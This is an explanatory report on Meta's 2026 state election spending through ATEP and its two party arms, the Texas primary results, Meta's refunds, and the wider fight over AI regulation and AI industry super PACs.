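On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill on AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it would override only state laws on AI development, for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. The draft met resistance from House Democrats within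 hours, and also from labour unions and consumer advocates, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call also quoted a safety group that said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

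Two days later, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick route to a law in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. At the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress looked unlikely to pass anything before the November elections, except possibly a weak measure on AI's electricity costs. Neither draft is known to have become law by early December 2026, so states can still pass and enforce their own AI laws.

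Baker is not known to have publicly taken a side on either draft. Both would give Meta the uniform rules that Rice asked for, but the Senate's version would impose federal controls stronger than those in the state laws Meta complained about in 2025.

### What his clients reveal about his beliefs

Baker has made no known public statement on alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta calls for "smart regulation" and "a shared commitment to innovation and safety", but that is the company's position and not necessarily his.

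Baker's client list is no better a guide. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, is a son of Joe Ricketts. Defending Our Values PAC, a Republican-focused super PAC, spent about $250,000 in early 2026 supporting the senator before his primary, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The PAC has ties to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency and has received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. In July, Public First Action began a $15 million campaign to win conservative support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

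Neither Baker's work for Meta nor his long service to the Ricketts family establishes his own views on AI regulation. The Meta work could suggest that he opposes most of it, while the $250,000 in super PAC support for Senator Pete Ricketts could suggest the opposite. But super PACs act independently of candidates, so the money does not establish what Ricketts thinks, and there is no evidence that Baker had anything to do with it.

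## How Meta's election money moved and what it bought

Meta put $65 million into groups that work on state elections in the 2026 cycle, its biggest election investment so far. ATEP received $45 million of it in September 2025. The other $20 million went to a group for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California.

ATEP has two arms. Forge the Future Project, which Baker leads, supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. Their first reports to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) covered the last weeks of 2025, when neither had received any money. An earlier version of Meta's political engagement page named only ATEP and the California group, but the page now lists all four.

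The table's figures for the two arms come from ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*, which compile the groups' IRS reports. The rest come from Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which draws on New York Times reporting.

| Group | Supports | Received | Known spending | Refunded to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEP | Both parties, outside California | $45 million | Finances the two party arms | $22 million |
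| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | $2.75 million by 31 March 2026 | $1.36 million by 31 March 2026 | None known |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | $2.75 million by 31 March 2026 | $694,332 by 31 March 2026 | None known |
| California group | California candidates | $20 million | About $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor | $3 million |

The claim that ATEP funded its arms is partly an inference. Anastasakos describes $65 million spread over four groups, the combined amount that ATEP and the California group received, so the arms' money presumably came out of ATEP's $45 million. But Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, read the Texas filings and reported that Forge the Future Project received $1.365 million from Meta itself in February 2026. The money was Meta's either way, but Waltens may have left out the middle step,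 or Meta may have paid the Texas committee directly.

### What the filings show

Section 527 organisations can take any amount from anyone, including companies, but most must report their finances to the IRS, naming donors who give $200 or more in a year and itemising payments of $500 or more. ProPublica's *527 Explorer*, a database of these reports, ranks ATEP tenth in the country by contributions over two years. ATEP received $45 million, about as much as the Democratic Party's national committee for state legislative races.

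The IRS reports come out slowly because a group may file quarterly in an election year. They list payments by recipient, so when the recipient is a consulting firm, the reader may not learn which candidate the money helped.

The Texas filings are better on that point because they break down the spending by candidate. Texas also requires a political committee's name to include any company that directly establishes, administers or controls it, so Baker's group appears there as "Forge the Future Project with Meta". The name of Ending Spending's Wisconsin fund had not shown voters who was behind it.

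A group that works only on state and local elections, and reports publicly to a state, can be exempt from filing reports with the IRS. For a group like Meta's in California, state records may be the main source. The press has reported three facts from the California group's disclosures: the $20 million it received, its support for Becerra and the refund. The support for Becerra amounted to 6 percent of what Meta gave the group.

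### The Texas primary

Texas held its primaries on 3 March 2026. Meta owns data centre campuses in the state, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for the session that begins in 2027. Forge the Future Project reported spending about $1.23 million on 12 Republicans, nearly all of it through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm, for digital advertising, mail and phone calls. That total is roughly nine tenths of what the group told the IRS it had spent by the end of March.

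| Candidate | Race | Spending | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | about $495,000 | Lost |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate, open seat | about $194,000 | Won |
| David Cook | State Senate, open seat | about $174,000 | Won |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate, open seat | about $152,000 | Won |
| Cole Hefner | State House, incumbent | nearly $38,000 | Survived |
| Cody Harris | State House, incumbent | nearly $38,000 | Survived |
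| Morgan Meyer | State House, incumbent | about $29,000 | Survived |
| Helen Kerwin | State House, incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Survived |
| Pat Curry | State House, incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Survived |
| Caroline Harris Davila | State House, incumbent | about $23,000 | Survived |
| Lacey Hull | State House, incumbent | about $21,000 | Survived |
| Janie Lopez | State House, incumbent | just under $9,000 | Survived |

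"Survived" is inferred from lists of the incumbents who didn't. The Texas State Rifle Association (TSRA, 2026) named three House members who lost outright, and The Texas Tribune (2026) named two more who seemed headed for runoffs. None of the five was on Meta's list.

By that count, 11 of the 12 candidates (92 percent) won or survived. They received about $735,000, only 60 percent of the money, because the candidate who lost had received the most.

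The 92 percent figure is very weak evidence of Meta's influence, because eight of the 11 were sitting House members, who nearly always win. TSRA counted 39 House incumbents with primary challengers, of whom 36 avoided outright defeat. Eight names picked at random from those 39 would include none of the three losers about half the time. Some of Meta's eight may have had no challenger, which would make avoiding a loss even easier. Without the House members, Meta's side won three of four races, and 51 percent of the dollars went to winners.

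Even the three open Senate seats are weak evidence that Meta's money made a difference. Cook and Ligon had the endorsement of Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate and has great influence with Republican primary voters. Ashby did not, and his opponent, Rhonda Ward, had a $2 million donation from a businessman aligned with the Texas secession movement, about ten times the $194,000 Meta spent on advertising for Ashby. If Meta's money made a difference anywhere, it was probably in his race. But Ashby was already a state representative, and he took 62.3 percent of the vote, according to *Texas Primary Election Recap* (2026), a travel industry newsletter. Meta's advertising is unlikely to account for a margin of about 25 points.

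Hancock's defeat was just as lopsided. Don Huffines, a former state senator, won more than 57 percent to Hancock's 23.6 percent, according to The Real Deal's *Real estate favorites head to runoffs in Texas Senate primary, AG race*. Hancock was the acting comptroller and had the backing of the governor, Greg Abbott, who supplied about two thirds of the $2.6 million Hancock's campaign spent in one two-week period. Huffines had led comfortably in the polls and won a late endorsement from Trump. Click2Houston's *Former state Sen. Don Huffines wins GOP primary for Texas comptroller* reported that the three leading candidates had spent $16 million by the final week, so Meta's half a million dollars was small by comparison. Hancock's loss, like the House members' success, is therefore a poor measure of what Meta's money can do.

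It's a little odd that Meta spent the most in Texas on the race for this office, since the comptroller collects taxes, pays the state's bills and estimates its revenue, but doesn't write AI law. The explanation may be that Meta has large data centres and so has an obvious interest in how a state taxes them. Waltens noted that Meta had not publicly set out its legislative priorities in Texas.

### Why spend on candidates who will win anyway?

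The roughly $215,000 spent supporting Texas House incumbents makes more sense as a way to earn goodwill than as an attempt to change who sits in the chamber. Ian Vandewalker, of New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf. He said an industry that has spent once and may spend again will get a hearing, and that some politicians may be afraid to cross it.

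Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more doubtful. He told the same paper that AI groups spend on people who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." If a legislator would have voted Meta's way anyway, Meta's money made a difference only if it got that legislator elected.

Both were talking mainly about AI super PACs in congressional races, but their arguments also apply to Meta's spending on the Texas legislature. Roberts's account fits the open Senate seats, where Meta could hope to add a friendly vote, while Vandewalker's fits the House incumbents better. Neither effect could show up in a Texas vote before the legislature meets in 2027. Even then, a vote against AI regulation by one of these Republicans would prove little unless there were some indication of how he or she would have voted without Meta's money.

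### What the advertisements said

Forge the Future Project launched its first digital advertisements in Texas in February, for Hancock, Ashby and Ligon. The Hancock advertisement praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education but did not mention AI or data centres, according to a Houston Chronicle article quoted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The Chronicle could not immediately get the full advertisements for Ashby and Ligon, so the Hancock one may not be typical of the campaign.

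It is typical of the industry, though. The Tribune found that most advertisements from AI super PACs in Texas congressional races never mentioned AI, while polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it and didn't want data centres nearby. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation of more than 300 online video campaigns, found some that contradicted each other. The Democratic arm of Leading the Future, the industry network, told Utah voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while the network's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

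These messages make sense if the advertiser only wants the candidate to win. Republican primary voters care about taxes and schools, and Baker, with years of experience in such races, would know that. But a candidate who wins this way has no mandate on AI.

### Illinois, other states and November

Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic arm, began in Illinois. By the end of March it had spent about half as much as Baker's group, although both had received the same amount. IRS data lists both arms' purpose as supporting or opposing state and local candidates, although Common Dreams said they were targeting congressional races.

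Little is recorded about Baker's arm after that. ProPublica's data on Forge the Future Project stop at 31 March 2026, when the group still had about $1.39 million unspent. Anastasakos reports that Meta's groups backed candidates of both parties in the primaries, particularly in states that were considering AI laws or moratoriums on data centres. But he doesn't name the Republicans or say how much Baker's arm spent in each state, and he gives no figure for that arm in the November election. Texas is the only place where its spending can be checked against results, and one state is a small sample for judging Baker's work for Meta.

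### The refunds

In July and August 2026, ATEP sent $22 million back to Meta in two payments. The California group returned $3 million in August. The New York Times reported the refunds on 16 October, less than three weeks before the election.

ATEP thus kept $23 million of its $45 million and the California group $17 million of its $20 million, a combined $40 million of the original $65 million. Meta had taken back 38 percent of the $65 million and 49 percent of ATEP's share. The $40 million includes whatever the groups had already spent, so it is the most they could have spent over the whole cycle unless Meta gave them more later.

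A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to say more. The simplest explanation, though an inference, is that the groups had more money than they could use. By the end of March, the two party arms had spent a combined $2.05 million, less than 5 percent of what Meta had given ATEP. Most primaries were also over by August, and primaries decide many state legislative seats because those seats are safe for one party.

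Another possible explanation is that the industry's money had become a liability for candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI super PACs had sharply reduced their spending on congressional races since the primaries, with only 5 percent of their direct spending going to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Meta's refunds fit that pattern, but Sledge's figures cover federal races, and there is no direct evidence that public anger changed Meta's plans. The two explanations could both be true, since Meta had less reason to leave $20 million idle if its help might hurt the candidates it wanted to elect.

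### Leading the Future's results

Meta finances its own groups, which are small compared with Leading the Future. Leading the Future works on congressional races and takes money from several large donors. It finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The South Carolina spending was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Meta's total reported spending on 12 Texans was about a quarter of that. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or its pro-regulation rival, Public First, lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

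Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its overall win rate would overstate its influence, as Meta's record in the Texas House does. In its best-known victory, in June, it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

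Meta was not the only one to pull back. By October some of the AI industry's leaders seemed to have lost faith in political spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

### The case against the spending, and Meta's defence

In September the Campaign Legal Center, which had tried to force the 45Committee to name its donors, published a broad attack on the AI industry's election money. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The center argued that this money drowns out ordinary voters, and cited a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres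 in their area. It called for more disclosure and stricter rules to keep outside spending independent of campaigns, and ultimately wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit.

Meta says its political activity ensures it "maintains a voice" in policy discussions that affect its business, employees and users. A committee of independent directors oversees the company's policy on political contributions, and Meta says it will publish its corporate contributions twice a year. It also promises to make no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return".

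Meta's defence is strongest on disclosure. It announced its groups, lists them on its website and is easy to identify in the filings, while the 45Committee's donors accepted far less disclosure. Greater transparency about donors, the mildest of the Center's proposals, would so change little for Meta. Its claim to be bipartisan is also more credible than Ending Spending's was, since the two party arms received equal sums. But supporting both parties doesn't make Meta neutral, because it says it wants to elect state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities", who can come from either party.

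The promise to expect nothing in return is harder to assess. It is believable if it means that Meta makes no deals with candidates, but Meta does hope they will do certain things in office, since that is its stated reason for the spending.

Critics have a stronger case when they object that the Hancock advertisement didn't mention AI. A Texan who saw it and looked up the sponsor could learn that Meta had paid for it, but not what Meta wanted from a comptroller. The omission weakens Meta's claim to be taking part in a public debate about AI, since the advertisement gave voters no argument about it. The law allows this, though, and political advertisers often choose a popular subject over the one they care about.
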